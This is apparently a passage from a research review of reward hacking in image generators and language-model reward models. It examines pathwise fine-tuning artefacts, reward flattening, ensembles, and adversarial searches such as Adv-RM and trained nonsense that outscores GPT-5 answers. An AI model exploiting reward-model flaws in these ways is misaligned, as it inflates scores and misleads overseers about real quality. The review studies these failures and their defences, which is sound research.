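Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) give the clearest report of fine-grained damage in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts, with ImageReward as the reward model, and compared their own sampling-based method with their re-implementations of several others, including ReFL and DRaFT. ReFL stops denoising at a random late step, jumps straight to an estimate of the finished picture, and sends the reward's gradient back through that jump. ReFL and DRaFT often produced over-detailed pictures with high-frequency noise, meaning patterns that change from one pixel to the next.

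| Method | ImageReward on DiffusionDB prompts | ImageReward on PartiPrompts | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.170 | 0.414 | Not ranked |
| ReFL (pathwise) | 1.290 | 0.832 | 4th |
| DRaFT (pathwise) | 0.818 | 0.632 | 3rd |
| Training weighted by reward | 0.438 | 0.624 | 2nd |
| Zhang and colleagues' method (sampling) | 0.845 | 0.731 | 1st |

A fifth method, RAFT, diverged and came last. ReFL had the highest score by a wide margin, but people ranked it second from the bottom, as expected from reward hacking. An aesthetic predictor would not have revealed the problem, because it scored ReFL's pictures slightly above the original generator's on DiffusionDB prompts (5.85 against 5.78). The ranking leaves out the original generator, so it doesn't show that ReFL made the pictures worse.

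If claim 3 is right, we would expect high-frequency noise. Natural pictures vary much less at fine scales than at coarse ones, so a fine pattern that predicted raters' choices would be a low-variance feature with a large weight. But raters may also like crisp detail up to a point, and a generator that went past that point would also make over-detailed pictures. Zhang and colleagues show examples of the noise but don't test whether fine patterns predict choices in ImageReward's training data.

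Zhang and colleagues suspect that direct access to the reward's gradient encourages hacking. The comparison with their own method supports this, since the methods shared a generator and a reward model, but it isn't a clean test. Five raters judged each pair over 400 prompts, but every pair set the new method against a rival, so the rivals can be ranked against each other only indirectly. The new method also included the generator's original training loss, added specifically to prevent over-optimisation, so either the sampling or this loss could explain its better pictures.

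### Guidance by ordinary and robust classifiers

Diffusion models offer a way to use a network's gradient without training the generator at all. In classifier guidance, each denoising step moves the unfinished picture a little along

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t),$$

the direction that makes a classifier more confident of the desired class $y$. Kim and Sim cite a 2022 paper by Kawar, Ganz and Elad in which ordinary classifiers degraded the pictures and adversarially trained ones reduced the problem.

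This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on the source of the gradient, because it changes the network's robustness and leaves the generator alone. The result agrees with the theorem that adversarial training turns a classifier's gradient towards the line between the class centres. However, it concerns classes rather than rewards. Adversarial training makes predictive features harder to move and can also smooth out sharp regions, so better pictures don't show which change helped. Guidance adds a further complication because the classifier has to classify half-denoised pictures, which an ordinary classifier is not trained on.

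A robust reward model would allow a direct test with preferences. Kim and Sim consider such a model impractical because adversarial training needs a larger network and more labelled data, so they altered the gradient of an existing reward model instead.

### Flattening the reward

Their method, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT, 2026), rests on their hypothesis that reward hacking takes place in sharp regions of the reward, while scores in gentler regions agree with human preference. They measure sharpness as the average fall in score when each picture $x$ moves a short distance $\rho$ in the worst direction:

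$$S_1 = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x) - \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert < \rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[r(x) - r\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x r(x)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

The hypothesis was tested by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT-$K$ on HPSv2 while tracking sharpness ($S_1$) and the scores of two held-out reward models, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness correlated negatively with both PickScore ($-0.802$) and ImageReward ($-0.669$).

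These correlations are strong, but the measurements come from successive stages of training. If sharpness rises and held-out scores fall during training, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. Kim and Sim also say they prefer the one-step approximation because it correlated best with the held-out scores, so the choice of measure favoured the hypothesis.

For small $\rho$, $S_1$ is close to $\rho$ times the average length of the gradient, so it measures how steep the reward is, not how much it curves. In the worked example with weights of 2 and 20, the gradient has length 20.1, but it would have length 2 without the faint feature. A non-robust feature can therefore make a reward ten times as sharp by this measure without any curvature or bug. However, the linear model cannot produce a change in $S_1$ during training, since its gradient is the same everywhere. The real reward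 must be curved at least enough to produce that change.

RSA-FT trains the generator on an approximate minimum of the reward over a small neighbourhood. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw noise and a prompt, and generate a picture $x_0$ with the current parameters $\theta$.
2. Find the change to the picture that lowers the reward fastest, $\delta = -\rho\,\nabla_{x_0} r / \lVert\nabla_{x_0} r\rVert$.
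3. Find the change to the generator's parameters that lowers it fastest, $\epsilon_\theta = -\rho_\omega\,\nabla_\theta r / \lVert\nabla_\theta r\rVert$.
4. Compute the gradient of $r\big(x_0(\theta + \epsilon_\theta) + \delta\big)$, treating $\epsilon_\theta$ as a constant, and use it to update the original $\theta$.

Step 2 resembles an adversarial attack that lowers the score. Step 3 applies the idea of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to the generator. The reward model stays fixed, which makes the method easy to add to existing ones. Kim and Sim added it to four pathwise methods, including AlignProp, which sends the gradient back through a random number of final denoising steps, up to all 50, and DRTune, which sends it through about a tenth of the steps, spread over the whole process. All four trained on HPSv2. The scores below are for prompts from the Human Preference Dataset (HPD).

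| Generator | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
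| DRTune with RSA-FT | 35.57 | 21.92 | 1.452 |

The last ImageReward figure is doubtful because the paper's text and ablation table both give 0.903 for the same combination, which is a much more ordinary gain. The ablation table also lists 0.932 for ReFL with RSA-FT.

The scores from before flattening show little sign of reward hacking. AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 and ImageReward but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. ReFL raised HPSv2.1 by 11.4 points, eight times as much as AlignProp, and also raised both held-out scores, PickScore and ImageReward. The paper says DRaFT-LV and AlignProp lower the held-out rewards, but on these prompts the only held-out score that fell was AlignProp's PickScore. On DrawBench, a second set of prompts, both methods lowered PickScore by less than 0.1 and raised ImageReward.

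The judging models may also have failed to detect some hacking. PickScore started from the same base network as HPSv2, so it may share its inherited weaknesses. ImageReward is more independent because it started from a different network, BLIP, but training with ReFL on ImageReward produced noisy pictures in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 annotators, which they describe as supporting evidence that is too small for definitive conclusions.

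The gains also appeared with larger generators, though some were tiny. With Stable Diffusion 3 on the HPD prompts, ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37, and DRTune lowered it to 22.33. Flattening raised both scores to 22.41, almost the same as the original generator's.

### What the benefit of flattening reveals

To see what flattening the picture's neighbourhood changes, write $g$ for the reward's gradient at $x$, $\hat g$ for the same gradient scaled to length 1, and $H$ for the matrix of the reward's second derivatives. When $\rho$ is small, the flattened gradient is

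$$\nabla r(x - \rho\,\hat g) \approx g - \rho\, H \hat g.$$

The second term vanishes for a linear reward, so any benefit from this part of RSA-FT must involve curvature. In image classifiers, sharp curvature was a sign of bugs, and SAM removed many of them. If the same is true of reward models, flattening would help by removing bugs from the reward's gradient, and bugs would account for much of the reward hacking in image generators. This would be evidence against claim 4.

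The analogy is weak, because a non-robust feature can be curved too. Suppose the faint feature $f$ in the worked example contributes $2\tanh(10f)$ to the score instead of $20f$. Near ordinary pictures, where $f$ is about zero, the slope is still 20, but the score levels off on either side. Flattening with a radius of 0.1 uses the slope at a point about 0.1 lower, where it is roughly 8.5. The pull on the feature drops by more than half, even though the feature is a real regularity in people's choices, not a bug. The drop is temporary, because the flattened slope returns to about 20 once $f$ has risen by 0.1.

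Flattening over the parameters can also work when the reward has no curvature. The parameter change in step 3 alters the generator's Jacobian, so even a linear reward with weights $w$ gives a different update, $J(\theta+\epsilon_\theta)^\top w$ instead of $J(\theta)^\top w$. Kim and Sim tested the two halves of the method separately. For AlignProp, flattening over the parameters alone raised HPSv2.1 to 31.56, compared with 30.98 for flattening over the picture alone. Both halves also helped ReFL. With DRTune, however, either half alone slightly lowered PickScore, from 21.91 to 21.83, and only the combination avoided the drop.

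Flattening also raised the training reward, HPSv2.1, with all four methods. The two held-out scores rose as well, which suggests that flattening made the optimisation itself more effective. If it had only stopped the generator from exploiting the reward model's errors, HPSv2.1 would be expected to fall or stay level. The largest gain went to AlignProp, which often sends gradients through long chains of denoising steps, where Clark and colleagues saw them explode. Without flattening, AlignProp had barely raised its training reward, so RSA-FT may have helped more by fixing a run that was failing to learn than by correcting one that had learned the wrong thing.

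The small size of the neighbourhood adds to the doubt. The best radius was 0.01 in total length, or about 0.00001 per value when spread evenly over the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 pixel picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is roughly a 350th of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A reward would need very high curvature for such a small shift to change its gradient much. Real reward models might have it, but Kim and Sim don't report how far the gradient turned, and that angle would show directly whether flattening the picture's neighbourhood had any effect.

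If flattening keeps a generator among ordinary pictures, its output should also stay closer to the original generator's. The evidence is mixed. With flattening, the FID (a standard distance between two sets of pictures) between ReFL's pictures and the original generator's fell from 76.4 to 48.7, but for DRTune it rose from 88.8 to 92.9.

### Learning only the noise

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, kept the reward's gradient and restricted what it could change. They worked with distilled generators, which need only one or a few steps to make a picture. Their method freezes the generator $g$ and trains a small network $f$ to adjust the starting noise $\varepsilon$. The loss is

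$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\lVert f(\varepsilon)\rVert^2 - r\big(g(\varepsilon + f(\varepsilon))\big)\Big].$$

The first term approximates the KL divergence between adjusted and ordinary noise. It omits a term that depends on how $f$ varies from one noise sample to another. If $f$ never changes by more than a fraction $L$ of the change in its input, the omitted term is at most $d(-\log(1-L) - L)$, where $d$ is the number of noise values. For 10,000 values, this bound is about 0.5 when $L$ is 0.01 and about 54 when $L$ is 0.1, so the approximation is guaranteed to be good only if $f$ varies very slowly. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that a frozen generator cannot increase the divergence, so keeping the noise close to ordinary noise keeps the pictures close to the original distribution.

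The most informative part of the paper is a demonstration with a deliberately crude reward, "redness", which is the red value of each pixel minus the average of its green and blue values. Fine-tuning the generator's weights directly made the pictures redder but wrecked them, and their ImageReward score dropped sharply. The learned noise made them redder with little loss of quality.

Redness is linear in the pixels, so it has no curvature to flatten. It is a fixed formula, so it contains no bug or learned feature, and overall colour is easy to see. Optimizing hard for redness, with no constraint on the generator, was still enough to ruin the pictures. Ruined pictures alone are therefore not evidence of a non-robust feature.

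In their main experiment, Eyring and colleagues used SANA-Sprint, a distilled generator with 0.6 billion parameters, and a reward that combined ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and a CLIP score. They measured the results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position.

| Denoising steps when generating | Original | Direct fine-tuning | Learned noise |
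|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The large drop from 0.73 to 0.62 with four steps probably overstates the harm done by reward hacking. Training used only one step, and with one step the drop was 0.03. Applying the altered weights four times in a row may cause further damage. The comparison between learned noise and direct fine-tuning also changes two things at once, because the learned noise comes with a penalty, and Eyring and colleagues consider the corresponding penalty for direct fine-tuning intractable.

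The gains from learned noise are more informative. The gradient came from the same reward models in both cases, but it improved an independent measure once the generator's weights were frozen. ReNO, which uses reward gradients to optimise the noise for each picture separately, did better still, scoring 0.81 for one-step generation. These gradients therefore contain plenty of useful guidance, and how much damage they do depends on what they are allowed to change. The argument about the Jacobian predicts this result for faint features, but the same result would be expected for bugs or garish colour, because a frozen generator will rarely produce any of these from nearly ordinary noise.

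### Artefacts without the reward's gradient

Generators trained by sampling also produce artefacts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports them in Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, after training with reinforcement learning. The paper classes this training separately from gradient-based methods such as ReFL and DRaFT, so the generator appears to have learned from scores alone.

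The rewards were HPS, which predicts human preference; Grounding DINO, an object detector; a fine-tuned multimodal model called ORM that judges whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of the first two. Training on HPS gave vivid, oversaturated pictures, and several metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or on ORM gave simpler scenes with the named object in the middle. Under every reward, the generator also produced structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

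The researchers then collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one unflawed picture and one containing such an artefact, and recorded which of the two each reward model scored higher.

| Reward model | Sound picture higher | Tie | Artefact higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

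HPS scored the picture with the artefact higher in about half of the pairs, so a generator trained on it gains nothing on average from producing artefacts. Many of these errors may instead be side effects of the generator being trained towards something else, such as colour, that the reward failed to prevent. If so, they fall outside all four ways of raising a score set out earlier, and a count of ugly pictures would overstate how much the generator had exploited any feature or bug. The aesthetic predictor, however, scored the picture with the artefact higher in 58% of pairs, more than chance would easily explain, so a generator trained on it might be rewarded for artefacts directly.

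It is also unclear how much harm the training did overall. On a benchmark scored by GPT-4o, training on HPS raised the smaller Janus-Pro's realism from 0.355 to 0.452, despite the artefacts, but lowered the larger version's from 0.547 to 0.475. The researchers then added a reward from a vision-language model prompted to look for artefacts, after tuning the prompt on about 200 pictures. With this reward, realism rose to 0.576 for the smaller model and 0.661 for the larger. The remedy relies on the artefacts being visible enough for a model to recognise from a written description.

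Pathwise training and sampling seem to produce different artifacts. Accounts of pathwise training describe pixel-level noise and excessive detail, while this study of sampling describes misshapen objects. The difference would fit the earlier argument that sampling is slow to find a faint pattern spread over many pixels. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the generators and most of the rewards were different, and vivid colour appears under both methods.

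### Whether visible damage can come from invisible features

One objection is that non-robust features seem unable to cause these failures. The failures are all plain to see, whereas a non-robust feature is one that can change without anyone caring.

The definition limits the size of the change, but training does not, and the objection confuses the two. Suppose a pattern of alternating lighter and darker pixels predicts choices, and nobody can see it at a strength of one step out of 255. If each training update strengthens it by a hundredth of a step, it will reach 30 steps after 3,000 updates, about the size of the alterations that people could see in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment. The reward model doesn't have to change for this to happen, and it will keep adding points for the pattern even after people can see it and dislike it.

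This reply makes the explanation possible but not likely, because visible shortcuts, overdone qualities and neglected structure also cause visible damage. The final picture doesn't show which of these is responsible, but weaker versions of the same change might. An experimenter could produce them by setting the LoRA multiplier very low, then ask raters to compare the pictures with the originals. If the reward model's score has already risen but raters choose the new pictures only about half the time, the early gain came from something people don't care about, either a non-robust feature or a bug. If raters already prefer the new pictures, the generator began by increasing a quality they want.

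Clark and colleagues published pictures at several multiplier settings but didn't run this comparison. The style changes smoothly as the multiplier rises, so at least part of what HPSv2 and PickScore rewarded was visible well before full strength. The pictures cannot show how much of the score increase had already occurred at the lowest settings.

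## Whether exploits carry over to other reward models and survive retraining

Claim 4 attributes most reward hacking to non-robust features and only a minority to bugs. Research on language models offers two ways to check this. One is to see whether outputs that exploit one reward model also score well with others. The other is to retrain a reward model until the exploit stops working and see whether its accuracy on ordinary comparisons falls. None of the results below involves a pathwise gradient, because language policies learn by sampling or developers pick the best of several replies. The results show weaknesses in reward models, but not which ones a gradient through the reward model would amplify.

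### Ensembles as a transfer test

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores developers combine. Researchers proposed ensembles as a defence against reward hacking. Ensembles also test whether an exploit carries over from one reward model to another, because an exploit that works on just one member raises the combined score only slightly.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$. The first takes their mean $\bar r$, and worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

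$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i - \bar r\big)^2.$$

Suppose five members all score an ordinary reply at 0, and a generator then finds an exploit.

| Effect of the exploit | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises one member's score by 6 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.68 |
| Raises all five scores by 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two conservative rules remove the reward for an exploit that works on only one member, but no rule helps against an exploit that works on all five.

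The ensemble members' scores also need a common zero for the lowest one to be meaningful, and the Bradley–Terry model does not provide one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small training penalty on $(r(a)+r(b))^2$, which keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

### Members that differ only in the fine-tuning seed

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human labellers. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models they optimised against had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble shared a pretrained network, training data and settings, and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues also mislabelled 25% of the comparisons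 in one version of the data to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

The first tests used best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 replies per prompt. The gold score never started to fall with either conservative rule, and it fell with the mean only when the labels were noisy. All three rules gave higher final gold scores than single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

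If models that differ so little disagree about an exploit, the exploit is probably a bug that depends on accidents of one training run. The larger benefit with noisy labels also fits this explanation, since Nakkiran's example with black and white squares showed that memorising wrong labels can make a network fragile.

However, the design hides non-robust features. The gold model learned from human preferences, and it both labels the training data and scores the final policy. If it learned a brittle pattern, that pattern is part of the "true" reward, and a policy that exploits it appears to improve. The experiment reveals only the failures that the smaller models do not share with the gold model, so it may overstate how important bugs are with human judges.

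*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later made the ensemble members even more alike by replacing three reward models with three linear output layers on one shared network, and reached similar gold scores. The layers use the same features and can differ only in how they weight them. The labels again came from a larger reward model. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison that favours more varied members, in which ensembles fine-tuned with LoRA resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear layers.

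### Members that differ in pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. For a third task, writing summaries consistent with their source, they trained reward models on labels for logical consistency. They first pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Language models of the same size differed only in the seed that set their initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each language model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task at each size.

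These 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about outputs that one of them had selected. When one reward model picked the best of $n$ replies, models built on the same pretrained network gave that reply a lower score, and models built on other pretrained networks scored it lower still. The gap persisted at every size. For two of the tasks, reward models from different pretrained networks chose different replies from the same 16 more than half the time.

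The gap between same-network and different-network judges suggests that some weaknesses come from the pretraining seed rather than from patterns in people's choices. Every reward model built on the same pretrained network can inherit such a weakness. An experimenter who tested the exploit only on those models would see it transfer and might mistake it for a predictive feature.

Ensembles of five reward models helped more when the members differed in pretraining seed than when they differed in fine-tuning seed. In best-of-$n$ sampling on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy. It did so 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied the fine-tuning seed and 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed.

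Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point, and the larger reward model's score sometimes fell as the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models, but also in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, it happened only at the smallest size.

The larger reward model, one of two automated judges, may have missed some of the reward hacking. It was trained on the same preference data as the other reward models, and the second judge, a PaLM 2 model not trained on those data, detected more. If the preference data contain brittle patterns, every model trained on them would tend to reward the same exploits, which would explain the difference. But the larger reward model was also a T5 network like the others, so it may have shared weaknesses that came from T5's architecture and pretraining text.

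### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that ensembles did not prevent, and described five.

| Task | Change during training | Pattern in the training comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful replies | Share of replies containing lists rose to about 50% | About 8% in preferred and rejected replies alike |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
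| Reddit summaries | Overlap with the original post doubled | Preferred summaries copied slightly more |
| Consistent summaries | Summaries became shorter | No preference pairs |
| Consistent summaries | Fewer summaries contained numbers | No preference pairs |

Length and copying weakly predicted choices, and optimisation greatly amplified both. This is what we would expect from claims 1 to 3, except that anyone can see when a summary is twice as long. Length and copying are therefore visible shortcuts, or qualities that people want up to a point. Such features should transfer between reward models as readily as non-robust ones.

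The lists are harder to classify. They were equally common in preferred and rejected replies, so lists did not predict choices on their own. Yet lists rose to about half of replies under three of the five reward models used alone, and under the ensemble. Separately pretrained models made the same error, so it is not a bug peculiar to one of them either. Lists may have gained weight through a correlation with some predictive feature, as in the earlier linear example. They might also help with some prompts and hurt with others, and the models might not have learned which. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest more generally that the policy moves to outputs far from the training comparisons, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

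The team found these five exploits by looking at the outputs, then chose a statistic to track each one. A change in spacing or word choice that no reader would notice could have grown just as much and been missed. The results show that reward models share errors, but this method was more likely to find visible ones.

### What shared errors have in common

Reward models in an ensemble may share an error because they have all learned the same non-robust feature or visible shortcut. They may also have fitted the same wrong labels, inherited the same flaw from a pretrained network, or extrapolated in the same way. Retraining from a different base network would reveal an inherited flaw, and retraining on fresh comparisons would reveal a memorised label. An exploit that survived both changes could still come from a non-robust feature, a visible shortcut or a shared extrapolation.

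Neither ensemble study used fresh comparisons, but Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in two, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Some of the gain was therefore specific to the training reward model or its half of the data. Both models' base networks were pretrained on the same data, so more varied base networks might have produced a larger gap.

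### An attack that looks for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack reward models with a method called Adv-RM. The attacker's reward for a reply $y$ was

$$r_1(y) - \lambda\, r_2(y),$$

provided that $r_1$, the reward model under attack, scored the reply above a threshold. The second reward model, $r_2$, counted eight to twelve times as heavily as the first, so the attacker learned to write replies that $r_1$ scored above average and $r_2$ scored very low. Human judges agreed that the attacks had succeeded in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one.

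The reward models had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, and another to replies without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other.

This result is weaker evidence for bugs than it seems, because the attack produces much of it by design. The attack penalises any reply that the second reward model also scores highly, so, like Nakkiran's image attack, it avoids features that different models share. The result shows that a deliberate search finds bugs easily, but not how often ordinary training exploits them.

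In the same paper, Bukharin and colleagues also tested ordinary over-optimisation. They trained a policy on a single reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. Under their strict criterion, which required a gold score in roughly the bottom few per cent of ordinary replies, only 1.3% of the policy's test outputs counted as successful attacks, against 100% for Adv-RM. The overtrained policy often wrote good replies with minor quirks such as too much formatting. In this setting, ordinary over-optimisation led to a visible shortcut far more often than to a severe bug. However, as in the work of Coste and colleagues, the gold standard was a reward model and could have shared brittle features with the one used for training.

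### Nonsense that outscores good answers

In *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (April 2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues reported that reward models can give very high scores to meaningless text. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning on the reward model's score alone, without the usual pressure to write readable text. They attacked two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 separately and compared the results with GPT-5's answers on 100 prompts.

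| Average score | Version built on Qwen3-8B | Version built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 8.12 | 17.48 |
| Random tokens | −7.94 | −3.42 |
| Trained nonsense | 16.86 | 33.64 |

Both reward models scored the trained nonsense above the GPT-5 answer 98% of the time. One scored random tokens above that answer 1% of the time, and the other never did. The high scores therefore depend on particular sequences found during training, rather than on a general tendency to overrate unfamiliar text.

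The scores also depended on length. When the team cut the outputs to under 1,024 tokens, both reward models gave them low or negative scores. The Llama-based model's score was only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, then rose above 30 at the full 2,048. The rise would probably be steadier if the nonsense contained a predictive feature that added a fixed amount with each repetition. But the jump may partly reflect the attacker's training, which had a limit of 2,048 tokens and did not favour shorter outputs.

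Human preference data are unlikely to contain anything resembling these outputs, which suggests a bug. Superposition could also explain them, since meaningless text might slightly activate many of the network's ordinary features and so produce activations like those of a good answer. The transfer test could help distinguish the two explanations, but Zhang, Huo and colleagues did not check whether nonsense produced by training against one reward model also scored well with the other. They also did not train a new reward model on the nonsense. Their finding shows how far a score can depart from human judgement, but it does not identify the kind of weakness responsible.

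### The same flawed answers shown to eight models

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave eight reward models the same pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed. For legal and policy questions, a language model added a single flaw to the sound answer while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the pairs. The reward models' weaknesses overlapped only partly. For one type of fake or unsupported authority, the share of pairs in which the sound answer scored higher ranged from 34% to 98%. When the flawed answer had lost its appropriate caveats, the range was 21% to 77%, so every reward model had some trouble with this flaw.

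No one optimised these answers against a reward model, so they do not directly test whether exploits transfer. But they suggest that a single held-out reward model is an unreliable check, because it might reject a flaw that most others reward, or the reverse.

### Whether removing an exploit costs accuracy

If an exploit relies on a useful feature, making a reward model ignore that feature should lower its accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons, because the feature helped the model predict choices. Removing a bug should not reduce accuracy in this way. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar drop in image classifiers, which became less accurate on unaltered photographs after adversarial training.

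The comparisons must come from the same source as the training data, because a benchmark can give the opposite answer. In the earlier example with two equally predictive features, removing feature 2 lowered the reward model's accuracy from about 92% to 84%. Now suppose a benchmark uses pairs balanced so that feature 2 has no connection with the right answer. Feature 2 would only add noise there, and removing it would raise the same reward model's accuracy from 76% to 84%.

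Three training methods allow a before-and-after comparison.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an ordinary reply preferred over an adversarial one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. The attack stopped working after two rounds.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, added comparisons between replies to different prompts to the reward model's training data. A reply written for the prompt beats one written for another, and two replies written for other prompts tie. If bold text is common among winning replies, the ties teach the reward model that bold text alone does not make a reply better. The method targets any feature of a reply that predicts choices regardless of the prompt, including length, formatting and stock phrases.

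Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, developed REFORM, which uses the reward model to steer a language model towards replies that the reward model will score wrongly. One version writes good replies that get low scores, and the other writes bad replies that get high scores. They generated these replies for the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model was most confidently right, added the failures to the data with corrected labels, and retrained the reward model.

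| Method | Test comparisons | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM (Bukharin and colleagues) | RewardBench | 83.29% | 83.99% |
| RRM (Liu, Xiong and colleagues) | RewardBench | 80.61% | 84.15% |
| REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang) | Held-out pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang) | Held-out pairs from BeaverTails, a safety dataset | 68.75% | 67.01% |

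Accuracy rose on the benchmark and fell slightly on the original data. This is consistent with the methods having removed useful features, but doesn't establish it, because the rises and falls come from different methods.

The benchmark gains do not show that the removed patterns were useless. Liu, Xiong and colleagues describe a dataset in which 80% of winning replies are longer, so a reward model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. A model that stopped counting would lose this advantage on that dataset but might score higher on RewardBench. Adv-RM's results may reflect such a trade-off, since its score fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on ordinary chat and rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on the hard chat items, some of which pair a sound answer with a polished but flawed one. These differences are small, and the team selected its training checkpoints by their RewardBench scores. The method also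 targets exploits that a second reward model rejected. Most of these were probably bugs, so removing them should reduce accuracy little even if ordinary reward hacking relied on predictive features.

The REFORM results come from the right kind of data but from only 512 pairs per dataset. The drops in accuracy amount to three pairs in one dataset and about nine in the other. Each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, and even if the old and new models ranked only 10% of pairs differently, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Both results are compatible with no loss or with a loss of three points. A real loss could also have another cause, such as errors in the labels that the procedure automatically assigned to the added replies.

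A larger test set would help, but it would still miss some features. In the linear model, a faint feature could supply 99% of the gain in score while improving accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, and detecting the effect of removing it would take roughly 50,000 held-out pairs. A small loss of accuracy therefore cannot rule out a non-robust feature, and a large loss does not establish one, because removing a visible shortcut also lowers accuracy substantially.

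Two other results show that the answer depends on what researchers remove. Liu, Bo and colleagues edited the output weights of their eight reward models to ignore directions linked to the flaws that each model handled worst. Accuracy on the other kinds of flaw changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points, with no consistent drop. In contrast, Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty lowered accuracy in every category of their benchmark. A method that targets particular failures may remove mostly bugs and shortcuts that the benchmark penalises, while a general penalty on wording may also remove patterns that help predict the right answer. Without held-out human choices from the original data, neither result can show which patterns predicted preferences.
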